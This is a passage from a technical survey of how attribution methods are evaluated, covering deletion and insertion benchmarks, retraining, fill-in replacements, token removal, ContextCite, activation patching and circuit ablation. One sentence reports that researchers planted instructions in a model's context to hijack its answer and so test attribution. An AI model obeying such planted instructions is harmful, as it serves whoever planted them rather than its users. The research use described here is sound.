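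Yadav and colleagues propose that the bank publish these settings in advance or commit to them cryptographically, so that it can't change them later without detection. The bank then proves to each customer, without revealing the model, that it computed the explanation with the committed settings and model. In their experiments with neural networks and standard LIME, producing a proof took at most a minute and a half, and checking it took about a tenth of a second. One could commit to the perturbations in a fidelity test in the same way. This would stop anyone from choosing them after seeing the results, but a bank could still commit to perturbations that leave its customers' questions unanswered.

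## Do feature-deletion benchmarks have the same problem?

A deletion test uses only an attribution's ranking of the features. The analyst removes the features in that order, reruns the model after each removal, and expects the score to fall quickly if the ranking is good. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* describes pixel-perturbation tests as the most popular way to compare attribution methods for images.

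A deletion test uses only the order of the features, so it avoids the mismatch of units that can ruin a comparison by infidelity. For the study-room classifier, 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, the Shapley value and Occlusion give different numbers, but both rank the book first and the other two equal, so a deletion test can't distinguish them. The analyst still has to choose what replaces the removed features.

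### From a ranking to a score

The study-room classifier gives a score of 5 when all three objects are present. The table shows how the score changes when the analyst removes them one at a time by setting them to 0.

| Order of removal | Scores along the way | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Book, desk, lamp | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 1.25 |
| Desk, book, lamp | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Desk, lamp, book | 5, 3, 3, 0 | 2.75 |

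If we plot the scores against the share of features removed, their average is the area under the curve. A smaller area means the ranking places the important features earlier. A random order gives an average of 2, so an explanation that scores above 2 is worse than a random order.

A deletion test can also remove the least important features first. A good ranking then keeps the score high for as long as possible, so a larger area is better. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds features, most important first. For the ranking in the first row, this gives scores of 0, 3, 3 and 5, which are the scores from removing the least important features first, in reverse order. The scores differ only if the two tests use different blanks.

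Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a benchmark for colour photographs. Earlier work had flipped the pixels of black-and-white images, so the test became known as pixel flipping. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank them by their attributions.
2. Replace the top-ranked square with random colours, run the network and record the score.
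3. Leave that square as it is, replace the next one, and continue until 100 squares, or 15.7 per cent of the image, are gone.
4. Average the drop from the original score over all the steps and all the images.

The score is the area over the curve, so here higher is better. On three sets of 5,040 images, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did best, deconvolution came second and the gradient came last. On one set, the gradient did worse than a random order.

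Samek and colleagues consider a region relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score, so they chose random colours rather than a specialised way of removing information. But random colours are quite specialised too, because a square of 81 independently coloured pixels almost always looks like television static, which photographs seldom contain. They also acknowledge that the gradient addresses a slightly different problem from a test that replaces whole squares, so part of the gradient's poor result comes from this mismatch.

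Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, popularised deletion and insertion curves, which plot the network's probability for one class against the fraction of pixels removed or added. They set deleted pixels to a constant value but began insertion from a blurred image, because the network might classify an oval region on a plain background as a balloon. They noted that blurring also gave every method a higher insertion score. They decided against blurring for deletion because the network could often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, and they wanted the score to fall as fast as possible.

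These observations about networks are sensible, but they show that benchmark designers have to decide how much each deletion should degrade the network's output. The comparison applied the same rules to every method, but RISE computes its attributions by fading pixels to zero, which is close to what the deletion test does.

Researchers also disagree about which curve to trust. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts near the original image, while insertion starts from a blank one. But the deletion curve ends at a blank image, and the area under the curve gives its last steps as much weight as its first. The same paper reports that sharply focused maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. Its own method leads the deletion benchmark, and RISE does well on insertion.

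### Missing information or a strange input

Suppose a network gives a photograph a 90 per cent probability of showing a dog. The analyst covers a patch of sky with a grey square, and the probability falls to 60 per cent. Perhaps the network used the sky as a clue that the photograph was taken outdoors. Or perhaps its training photographs had no grey squares in the sky, and a square anywhere else would have lowered the probability just as much. The deletion curve falls by 30 percentage points in either case, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

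*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrates the problem by including a map of random noise in a comparison of attribution methods. The map contains no information about the network, but deleting pixels in the order it ranks them scatters holes across the image and separates the remaining pixels from their neighbours. Both this separation and the loss of the information in the deleted pixels lower the score.

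A steep curve can also come from a ranking that happens to pick pixels whose replacement misleads the network. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) tested three methods and filled the deleted pixels from their surroundings to avoid visible artefacts. The curve for Integrated Gradients had by far the steepest initial drop, then levelled off. The review associates this with adversarial examples, small changes that mislead a network, and notes that Occlusion and LRP did not produce them. If that is right, Integrated Gradients got the best early score by picking pixels whose replacement misled the network.

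The choice of replacement would matter even if models behaved sensibly on every input. The lender's linear formula gives the applicant with an income of 50 and debts of 10 a score of 560. The table shows the two possible deletion orders under two replacement rules.

| Replacement | Income first | Debt first | Lower average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 560, 460, 500 | 560, 600, 500 | Income first |
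| Average applicant (60, 10) | 560, 580, 580 | 560, 560, 580 | Debt first |

Attributions computed with a baseline of zero rank income first, while those computed with the average applicant as the baseline rank debt first. Each set of attributions scores better when the test uses its own baseline, just as each surrogate scored better on its own neighbours.

This happens whenever the features act independently. Deleting a feature then lowers the score by its contribution relative to the replacement value, no matter which other features are already deleted, so deleting the features with the largest contributions first keeps the curve as low as possible. No attribution can therefore score better than one computed with the test's own replacement. When features interact, the best order is harder to find, but it still depends on the replacement.

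### How rankings change with the replacement

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) varied only the replacement for deleted pixels and recorded how the methods ranked each time. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used all 10,000 test images. They compared the absolute gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (which is related to LRP), and an edge detector, which traces outlines in the image without using the network.

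The researchers deleted up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image, replacing them with either the dataset's average colour or random colours. When they deleted the most important pixels first, gradient times input did best with the average colour and SHAP did best with random colours. The absolute gradient and deep Taylor decomposition did equally well with the average colour, but the absolute gradient did better with random colours.

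Deleting the least important pixels first ranked the methods in the same order under both replacements, but this was the reverse of the order from the other test. Deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector now had the best scores, although the edge detector does not use the network at all. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these with the average colour removes little that the network needs. The edge detector therefore scored well because of the uniform areas in photographs.

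SHAP and gradient times input did worse than a random order in this test. Both give their lowest scores, which are negative, to pixels that count against the prediction, and deleting those pixels should raise the network's confidence. But confidence was already above 99 per cent for 59 per cent of the images, where it could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images with confidence of 80 per cent or less, both methods beat the random order.

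Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether the test ranked the methods in the same order on different images. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if agreement is no better than chance. Without the edge detector, alpha was 0.37 with average colours and 0.13 with random ones. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Low agreement may not be a fault of the test, since one method could explain frogs better and another ships. The fall from 0.37 to 0.13 is stronger evidence of a problem with the test, because only the replacement colours changed. Tomsett and colleagues studied a single small network and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

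In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) ran 40 versions of the test on 100 photographs, combining two networks, four patch sizes and five kinds of replacement. The replacements were the average colour of the dataset, pieces of a random training image, colours from the same image, a fill-in based on the surrounding pixels, and new content from a diffusion model (a generative network that can repaint missing parts of a picture). The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings of six attribution methods and a random order when the most important patches were replaced first, and 23 when the least important were replaced first.

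Their example of three methods shows how far the results can diverge.

| Place | Training-image pieces, most important first | Training-image pieces, least important first | Diffusion model, most important first | Diffusion model, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Gradient | Gradient | LRP |
| 3 | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Gradient |

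Integrated Gradients comes first in two columns and last in the other two. But the counts of 17 and 23 probably overstate the effect of the replacement. The 40 versions include two networks, and a method may really be more faithful to one than the other. With only 100 images, methods of similar quality can also swap places by chance, and each swap counts as a new ranking.

### A random order as a yardstick

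Blücher and colleagues offer an explanation for these reversals. They delete patches in a random order and record the average probability the network gives the original class. If the replacement is harsh, the probability collapses even for a random order, so deleting the most important patches first can't make it fall much faster. If the replacement is mild, the probability stays high even for a random order, so deleting the least important patches first can't keep it much higher. Harsh replacements therefore suit tests that delete the least important patches first, and mild ones suit tests that delete the most important first.

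The experiment supports this. When the most important patches were removed first, the gap between the methods' curves had a correlation of 0.88 with the random-order probability. When the least important patches were removed first, the correlation was −0.92.

Blücher and colleagues also treat a high random-order probability as a sign that the network's predictions on the altered images are reliable. This seems too generous, because a replacement that left every pixel unchanged would have the highest possible probability but make the test useless. When a diffusion model repaints a missing ear, the probability can stay high because the picture looks natural or because the ear is back, and the measure can't distinguish between the two.

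How strange an altered image is depends on the network as well as the image. Blücher and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture but different training. When they covered patches with a constant colour, one network's confidence fell quickly, while the other still recognised heavily covered photographs because it had learned during training to ignore blank patches. Covering patches with pieces of other training images lowered confidence quickly, even though the pieces came from real photographs, because they conflicted with what remained of the original.

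To make the test less dependent on the replacement, Blücher and colleagues subtract the most-important-first area from the least-important-first area. For the study room, this gives 2.75 − 1.25 = 1.5. The subtraction cancels the random-order level, and the best possible result no longer depends on it. Across the 40 versions, the combined score produced only 7 rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring and low-ranked methods.

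That is an improvement, and a ranking that holds across so many replacements is unlikely to come from any one of them. But the subtraction removes only an overall shift in the curves. In the lender's case, ranking income first has a combined score of +46.7 when the replacement is zero and −6.7 when it is the average applicant, so the winning ranking still changes with the replacement.

The experiment also suggests how much an attribution gains by using the same replacement as the test. When the test filled patches from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values based on the same fill-in had a combined score of 0.47. Shapley values based on average colours, the worst mismatch, scored 0.40. This was still higher than LRP (0.35) or Prediction Difference Analysis (0.33), so the choice of replacement does not fully explain the ranking.

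Blücher and colleagues conclude that removal-based explanations are significantly more faithful than those that score individual pixels. But the comparison isn't neutral, because the Shapley values measured the effect of removing groups of the same 25 patches that the test removed. The other methods scored individual pixels, and the researchers then averaged those scores within each patch.

### Choosing the settings to win

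If reasonable settings produce different winners, someone can search for settings that make their preferred method win. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) did this deliberately in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They compared LRP, the gradient and KernelSHAP on four image datasets, using only settings common in the literature. They could choose among three batch sizes for deleting pixels, three replacements for those pixels (two kinds of noise and a blur), and whether to normalise the attributions. These choices give 18 combinations, which is few enough to try them all.

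For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, replacing pixels with uniform noise gave areas of 20.2 for the gradient, 23.9 for KernelSHAP and 25.2 for LRP. Lower is better, so the gradient ranked first. Using a blur instead put LRP first with 19.3, ahead of the gradient with 23.0 and KernelSHAP with 24.9.

On a set of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
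|---|---|---|---|
| No method (starting settings) | 21.3 | 23.3 | 22.1 |
| LRP | 43.5 | 47.4 | 45.3 |
| Gradient | 25.9 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.4 | 20.0 | 19.6 |

The last two rows differ by very little, and the researchers report no uncertainty for these areas, so the gradient and KernelSHAP may have tied. LRP's fall from first to last is much clearer. The manipulation did not change the winner on two of the four datasets, where the gradient came first under every set of settings the search selected, although its lead was sometimes very small.

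As a defence, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every setting and averaging the ranks. Across all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41. With three methods, this scale runs from 0 for always coming first to 0.67 for always coming last, and a random order would give each method 0.33. The averages are therefore weak evidence about which method is best, and that uncertainty is probably warranted. An average rank is harder to manipulate than a single score, but somebody still has to decide which settings to include. Adding several kinds of noise, for example, would give noise more weight than blur.

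### A test on breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show what can happen when the replacement values are extreme. They trained a network to sort breast MRI scans into those with no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, then ran deletion tests on 116 scans with four kinds of removal. Black and white masking used values ten standard deviations below and above the mean, outside the range of any scan in the test set. Another kind used the lowest intensity in the scan itself.

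The fourth kind, attention masking, needs no replacement value. The network is a transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines them through attention. The researchers excluded the deleted patches from attention, so the network computed its prediction without them.

The table shows the areas for a random order and three attribution methods, where a lower area is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines the network's attention weights with gradients.

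| Removal | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Under black masking, all the areas are close to one third. A three-class network that gave the same answer for every masked scan would score exactly one third, averaged over the classes. The black patches seem to have disrupted the network so badly that it hardly mattered where they were. HiResCAM looks slightly worse than guessing in this row, but it is clearly better under attention masking.

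The best method beats a random order by 0.009 with black masking, and by 0.077, 0.153 and 0.176 in the rows below. This lead grows with the random-order area, as Blücher and colleagues would predict for a test that deletes the most important patches first.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the kind of removal, but their results support only the weaker claim that the kind of removal mainly determines whether the test can separate good methods from bad ones. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM have the two lowest areas in every row, and they change places only where their confidence intervals overlap. The network was right only 57 per cent of the time, and the study covers a single task, so other networks might respond differently to the same masks.

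### Retraining the model

If the problem is that the model has never seen deleted features, one remedy is to train a model on them. Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2019, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The analyst computes an attribution for every training image, replaces the top-ranked pixels, and trains a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered images. If the pixels were important, the new network should be much less accurate. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several attribution methods performed about as well as a random ranking in this test.

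One objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. For example, the pay model 30 + experience gives the same predictions as 9 + age for everyone in the data. A correct attribution gives experience all the credit. But if the analyst deletes experience and retrains, the new model can use age instead and lose no accuracy, so the correct attribution scores no better than one that gives age all the credit. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similarly redundant, which could explain some of the near-random results.

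The blank areas left by deletion can also reveal the class. If an attribution method always highlights the top of the picture for birds and the bottom for cars, the retrained network can learn to recognise the class from the position of the blank area. Its accuracy then stays high, and the method gets a poor score even if it found the right pixels. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, and Tomsett and colleagues left it out of their study partly because it can score only a whole method and not individual explanations.

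F-Fidelity compromises by fine-tuning the model on randomly masked inputs and then running the deletion test on the fine-tuned version. The masks don't depend on the explanation, so their shape can't reveal the class during training, and one round of fine-tuning is enough to compare every method. But fine-tuning also changes the model. When experience is masked, the best the pay model can do is learn to use age. Deleting experience then has no effect on the fine-tuned model, even though the original model used only experience.

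This worry is realistic. In the two networks that Blücher and colleagues compared, training alone changed how the same architecture responded to blank patches. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) also modifies the network's training, to raise Krippendorff's alpha. A developer who plans to deploy the modified network can reasonably use such a test, because the explanations then describe the network that people will use, but an auditor who has to examine an existing network can't.

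### Better replacements

ROAD uses the original model without retraining it, and is meant to make the replaced pixels less conspicuous. It uses noisy linear imputation, which sets each deleted pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise. If three neighbouring pixels are missing from a row between values of 10 and 50, they become roughly 20, 30 and 40. This avoids sharp edges, so the shape of the deleted region is less likely to affect the network's output.

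However, a fill-in can preserve what it is supposed to remove, especially in a small patch, as happened when the average colours failed to hide the Eskimo dog. A large gap becomes a smooth blur, which is about as unusual in a photograph as a grey square. Blücher and colleagues similarly found that their own fill-ins left the network more confident when the patches were small. The analyst also has to choose the weights and the amount of noise.

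Attention masking avoids fill-ins, but it works only on whole patches in transformers. Poolpol and colleagues prefer it partly because it separates the methods more clearly. Clear separation from a random order is a good sign, since a random order contains no information about the network, but clear separation between two real methods is weaker evidence because the kind of removal may suit one of them. Masking also gives the network an incomplete set of patches, which it may not have learned to handle. Reassuringly, Blücher and colleagues found that omitting patches from a transformer closely matched repainting them with a diffusion model, both in the output and in the network's internal features.

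Another approach is to generate images whose parts can be removed without leaving a hole. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a set of synthetic birds from which a researcher can remove individual parts. Removing the beak, for example, gives a complete picture of a bird without a beak. This works only for computer-generated images, and removing the beak is still a different test from swapping it for another bird's beak.

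### Does any repair remove the choice?

The pay example lets us compare most of these approaches on one prediction. The original model predicts pay as 30 + experience, so for the 61-year-old with 40 years of experience it predicts 70. The average experience in the data is 20.5 years.

| What happens to the deleted feature | Drop after deleting experience | Drop after deleting age |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with zero | 40 | 0 |
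| Replace it with the average | 19.5 | 0 |
| Fill it in from the other feature | 0 | 0 |
| Remove it from the data and retrain | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tune the model on masked inputs | 0 | 0 |

Choosing among these rules is again a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. The first two correctly identify experience as the only feature the model uses, but they require running it on people unlike anyone in the data. The last three avoid such people but can't show whether the model uses age or experience.

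The features in this example are perfectly redundant, which is the worst case. In a photograph, the rest of the picture only partly determines what a missing patch contained, so all five approaches would usually show some drop. But they would still measure different things, and redundant features would still do worse under the last three.

The repairs can therefore reduce the confound between missing information and strange inputs, sometimes by a lot. The breast scans show how much a better removal method can improve a test. But every repair still depends on a choice about what it means for a feature to be absent. That choice lies in the training data for ROAR and F-Fidelity, in the fill-in for ROAD, and in the network's architecture for attention masking.

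## Does the problem recur in language models?

A sentiment classifier should label the sentence "The film was not good" as negative. To measure the effect of "not", an analyst can delete it, replace it with another word, such as "very", or replace it with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word. Deleting "not" or replacing it with "very" produces ordinary English with the opposite meaning, while the mask token produces a string that nobody would write, so a fall in the negative score means something different in each case.

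The same choice comes up again inside the network, because researchers also remove a language model's internal components to see what they do.

### Removing words from a sentence

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing tokens (words and pieces of words) from a language model's input. They trained two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify text, removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random, and measured the loss of accuracy. The loss was smallest when they replaced the removed tokens with mask tokens or excluded them from attention. On film reviews, setting a token's embedding to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more than using a mask token did. Replacing the removed tokens with words from another language model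 regularly lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method did.

Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a sign of how familiar the altered text is to the model. This works poorly for the filled-in text, which is probably the most natural of the five, because a new word can change the meaning of a sentence, as "very" does in the example. The model should then change its answer.

Hase and colleagues' main argument is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and do not expect it to depend on the random seed. Suppose a classifier has learned to label single words, and an analyst explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. Each attribution is the word's score minus the mask token's score, but the training data contained no mask tokens. Two copies of the classifier, trained with different random seeds, might both give "superb"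 a positive score of 0.95 but give the mask token 0.5 and 0.9. The attribution of "superb" would then be 0.45 in one copy and 0.05 in the other, although both had learned the same thing about the word.

As a remedy, they trained the classifiers on both the original texts and copies with at least half of the tokens randomly removed. This lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average, raised accuracy on altered text by up to 22.9 points, and nearly eliminated the differences between the removal methods they tested.

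The new training also changed which explanations scored best. One test keeps only the words that an explanation selects and records how far the model's confidence falls, so a smaller fall is better. Before the new training, the fall on a dataset of sentence pairs was 11.9 points for Anchors, which searches for a set of words sufficient to determine the prediction, and 20.0 points for LIME. Afterward, LIME scored better, with a fall of 27.1 points against 31.0 for Anchors. Like F-Fidelity, the new training changes the model being explained.

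These classifiers are small by current standards. Newer language models were trained on far more text, including fragments and lists, so an input with a missing word may differ less from their training data. The argument about random seeds still applies to any input for which the training data don't determine the model's output.

### Removing passages from the context

Someone who gives a chatbot several documents may want to know which passage led to a particular statement in its answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, answer this with a method that closely resembles LIME:

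1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Draw random subsets of the sentences, with every subset equally likely, and delete the rest.
3. For each subset, compute the probability p that the model generates the original statement.
4. Fit a sparse linear surrogate to the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and use its coefficients as attributions.

The log odds suit a linear surrogate better than the probability because they are unbounded. Usually only a few sentences matter, and this sparsity reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

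Fitting a surrogate also helps when documents repeat one another. If either of two articles is enough for the model to make a statement, deleting one at a time gives both a score of 0, as occlusion does for redundant features. Without its sparsity penalty, ContextCite splits the total change in the log odds equally between them.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on three datasets and two models, with up to 1,000 examples from each dataset. The first test was a deletion test, scored by the fall in the statement's log probability. The second deleted random sets of sentences and compared the predicted effects with the actual ones. ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, semantic similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. The second test favours ContextCite, which fits its surrogate to the same kind of random deletion.

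In a third, more independent experiment, the researchers hijacked the model's answer by planting instructions in the context, so they knew what had caused it. ContextCite ranked the planted instruction first in more than 95 per cent of cases.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one could insert a placeholder instead of deleting text. Consider the passage "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903. She won another in 1911." Deleting the first sentence, or replacing it with a placeholder, removes a fact but also leaves "She" without a name, so the first sentence may get credit for a statement about 1911.

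Still, a document with a sentence missing usually looks like an ordinary document, and a user can choose to leave a passage out. On two question-answering datasets, keeping only the highest-scoring sentences improved the model's answers. Someone who wants to shorten a context this way needs to know the effect of deletion.

### Patching activations

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithms inside neural networks. They often perturb a model's activations, the numbers its components produce as it processes an input. In a language model, these components include attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately.

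Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.

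If the model answers "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, the component matters for producing that answer. Write a for its activation in the corrupted run, a′ for its activation in the clean run, and m for the output of interest. The component's effect is

m(a′) − m(a).

This is the same kind of measurement as occlusion, applied to a component instead of a patch of an image. It needs a separate run for every component, which becomes expensive when researchers want to test thousands of connections. Attribution patching estimates all the effects with a single backward pass:

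m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a,

with the gradient taken at a. If the activation is a list of numbers, the estimate is the sum of these products. It is a version of gradient times input, with the difference between the two activations in place of the input, and it is exact when m is linear in the activation.

The estimate can be badly wrong when m curves. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two names, and the share it gives to the first is 1/(1 + e^(−a)). If a is −5 in the corrupted run and 5 in the clean run, patching raises the share from 0.007 to 0.993, a change of 0.99. The gradient at −5 is only 0.0066, so attribution patching estimates a change of 10 × 0.0066, or about 0.07. Starting from the clean run gives the same underestimate, because the curve is nearly flat at both ends. This is the saturation problem again, and Integrated Gradients would recover the 0.99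 but would need more passes.

### Noise or a matched prompt

Zhang and Nanda compare two ways to corrupt a prompt. One adds strong random noise to the embeddings of its key words. The other replaces those words with similar ones that have the same number of tokens, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower".

The researchers first compared noise with matched prompts on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the MLP layers around the 16th stood out clearly. This agrees with earlier work that also used noise and located factual recall in the early and middle layers. The peak with noise was two to five times as high as the peak with matched prompts, depending on how many neighbouring layers the researchers patched together. On some arithmetic tasks with another model, however, matched prompts gave the sharper peak.

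A second experiment suggests why the results differ. GPT-2 small, a smaller model, completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", partly through attention heads called name movers, which copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention. A matched replacement switched the roles of the two names and left the pattern intact. Noise reduced the correct name's share to 0.26, with 0.21 going to the other name.

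Zhang and Nanda then restored the activations of the heads that normally direct the name movers. The model's preference for the correct name recovered to 1.04 after a matched replacement but only to 0.49 after noise, on a scale where 1 means complete recovery. They call this evidence tentative, but it fits their suspicion that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms as well as removing information. These two effects are also hard to tell apart when a grey square covers part of a photograph.

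A matched prompt has an advantage over a grey square because the replacement has a clear meaning. Replacing "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum" produces an ordinary prompt with its own correct answer, "Rome", and shows which components carry the information that distinguishes the two landmarks. A photograph with a grey square on it has no comparable alternative answer. Swapping one bird's beak for another's would be closer, but names are much easier to swap cleanly than parts of photographs.

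Both prompts ask for a location, though, so a component that prepares the model to name a place may have no measured effect. The results also depend on which words are replaced. In the name task, changing the second "John" detected at most one of the three name movers, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" found all three with almost every technique, because it traces different information. Zhang and Nanda suggest noise as a fallback for prompts that have no good match.

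The choice of which output to record can also hide an effect. After a matched replacement, the probability of the original name was only 0.03. A head that suppresses that name could therefore lower its probability by at most 0.03, and this measure missed one of the two known heads of this kind. The difference between the two names' logits (the scores a model computes before converting them to probabilities) has no such lower limit, and using it detected both heads.

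### What replaces a removed component

Ablation means disabling a component to see how much worse the model performs. Zero ablation sets its activation to zero, mean ablation uses its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its activation from another prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) adds a fourth option, the constant that keeps the model's output closest to the original on average.

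Suppose a component's activation is 1 on half of the prompts and 3 on the other half, and the rest of the model squares it. The original outputs are 1 and 9.

| Ablation | Replacement | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 41 |
| Resample | 1 or 3 at random | 32 |
| Mean | 2 | 17 |
| Optimal | About 2.24 | 16 |

Among replacements that do not depend on the prompt, the optimal constant has the lowest error. A random replacement cannot have a lower error, because its error is an average of the errors of different constants.

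Li and Janson use this fact to separate two effects, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing occurs when the replacement gives the rest of the model false information, for example by making one prompt look like another. In the table, deletion accounts for at most 16 of the error under zero ablation, and spoofing accounts for the other 25.

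On the name task in GPT-2 small, the loss under optimal ablation for the median component was 11 per cent of the loss under zero ablation, 18 per cent of the loss under resampling and 33 per cent of the loss under mean ablation. Optimal ablation has the lowest loss by definition, so only the size of these gaps is informative. Their size suggests that much of the importance the other methods assign to components comes from the values they substitute.

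The comparison with matched prompts is better evidence, because the definition of optimal ablation does not guarantee the result. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from matched prompts, compared with 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

"Optimal" still refers only to how well the model could perform a given task without the component. The best constant depends on the prompts and the loss. If most of the prompts had the answer "Mary", for example, the best constant might push the model towards "Mary".

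### How faithful is a circuit?

A circuit is a small part of a model that researchers believe is responsible for the model's behaviour on a task. To test one, they usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains. For the name task, the score is the remaining gap between the logits of the correct and incorrect names, as a percentage of the gap in the full model. The circuit originally discovered for this task had a reported score of 87 per cent.

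Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with different ablation methods. They ablated whole components or single connections, used mean or resample ablation, and ablated at every token position or only at those outside the circuit. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent and others gave scores below 0, meaning that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. The combination that best represents the original claim about the circuit had a median score well above 100 per cent.

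The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model has gaps of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has gaps of 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the full model's gives 100 per cent, but averaging the two percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5. Miller and colleagues found that the second calculation gave much higher scores for the real circuit. A few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model's gap is close to zero. Some of the instability therefore comes from the scoring formula rather than the ablation.

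The effect of the ablation is clearer in a task where the model has to name an athlete's sport from three possibilities. With mean ablation of everything, it was right about a third of the time, as if it were guessing. With resample ablation it was never right, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport, which removed the right answer and inserted a wrong one.

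The strongest evidence comes from a tiny transformer that researchers compile from a known program instead of training. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary under resampling, which substitutes the same information from another input, but essential under zero ablation, which removes that information. Both results are correct, and the disagreement is about whether tracking position counts as part of the task.

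This disagreement had already distorted a benchmark of three algorithms that search for circuits automatically. The algorithms used resampling, but researchers compared their results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, and none fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues later adapted two of the algorithms to search for connections and compared all three with the circuit that resampling requires. All three recovered it perfectly.

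For the name task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should include only the mechanism that selects the right name.

Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation is a better test of circuits in general. Among circuits with 1,000 connections, those they found with optimal ablation had 88 per cent lower loss than those found with resampling, 62 per cent lower than with mean ablation and 32 per cent lower than with matched prompts. The first two comparisons favour optimal ablation by construction, but the third does not, because a matched prompt can preserve useful information about the original prompt.

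Li and Janson also found that, under optimal ablation, the hand-built circuit for the name task was close to the best possible for its size. The best alternative had 29 per cent lower loss, whereas under the other ablations, smaller circuits had 84 to 85 per cent lower loss than the hand-built one. They see this as support for their method, since the hand-built circuit reflects a detailed study of the model. But it supports the method only if the hand-built circuit is right, which a faithfulness score is supposed to test.

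### Attributions for learned features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attribution methods can identify the features that affect a language model's output. The study is small, covering one layer of GPT-2 small and one task, the sentiment of film reviews, with 116 features in its main comparison.

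They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict sentiment from the features, and explained its predictions with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of gradient times input. They then increased each feature inside the language model and recorded how the logit of "wonderful" changed relative to that of "awful".

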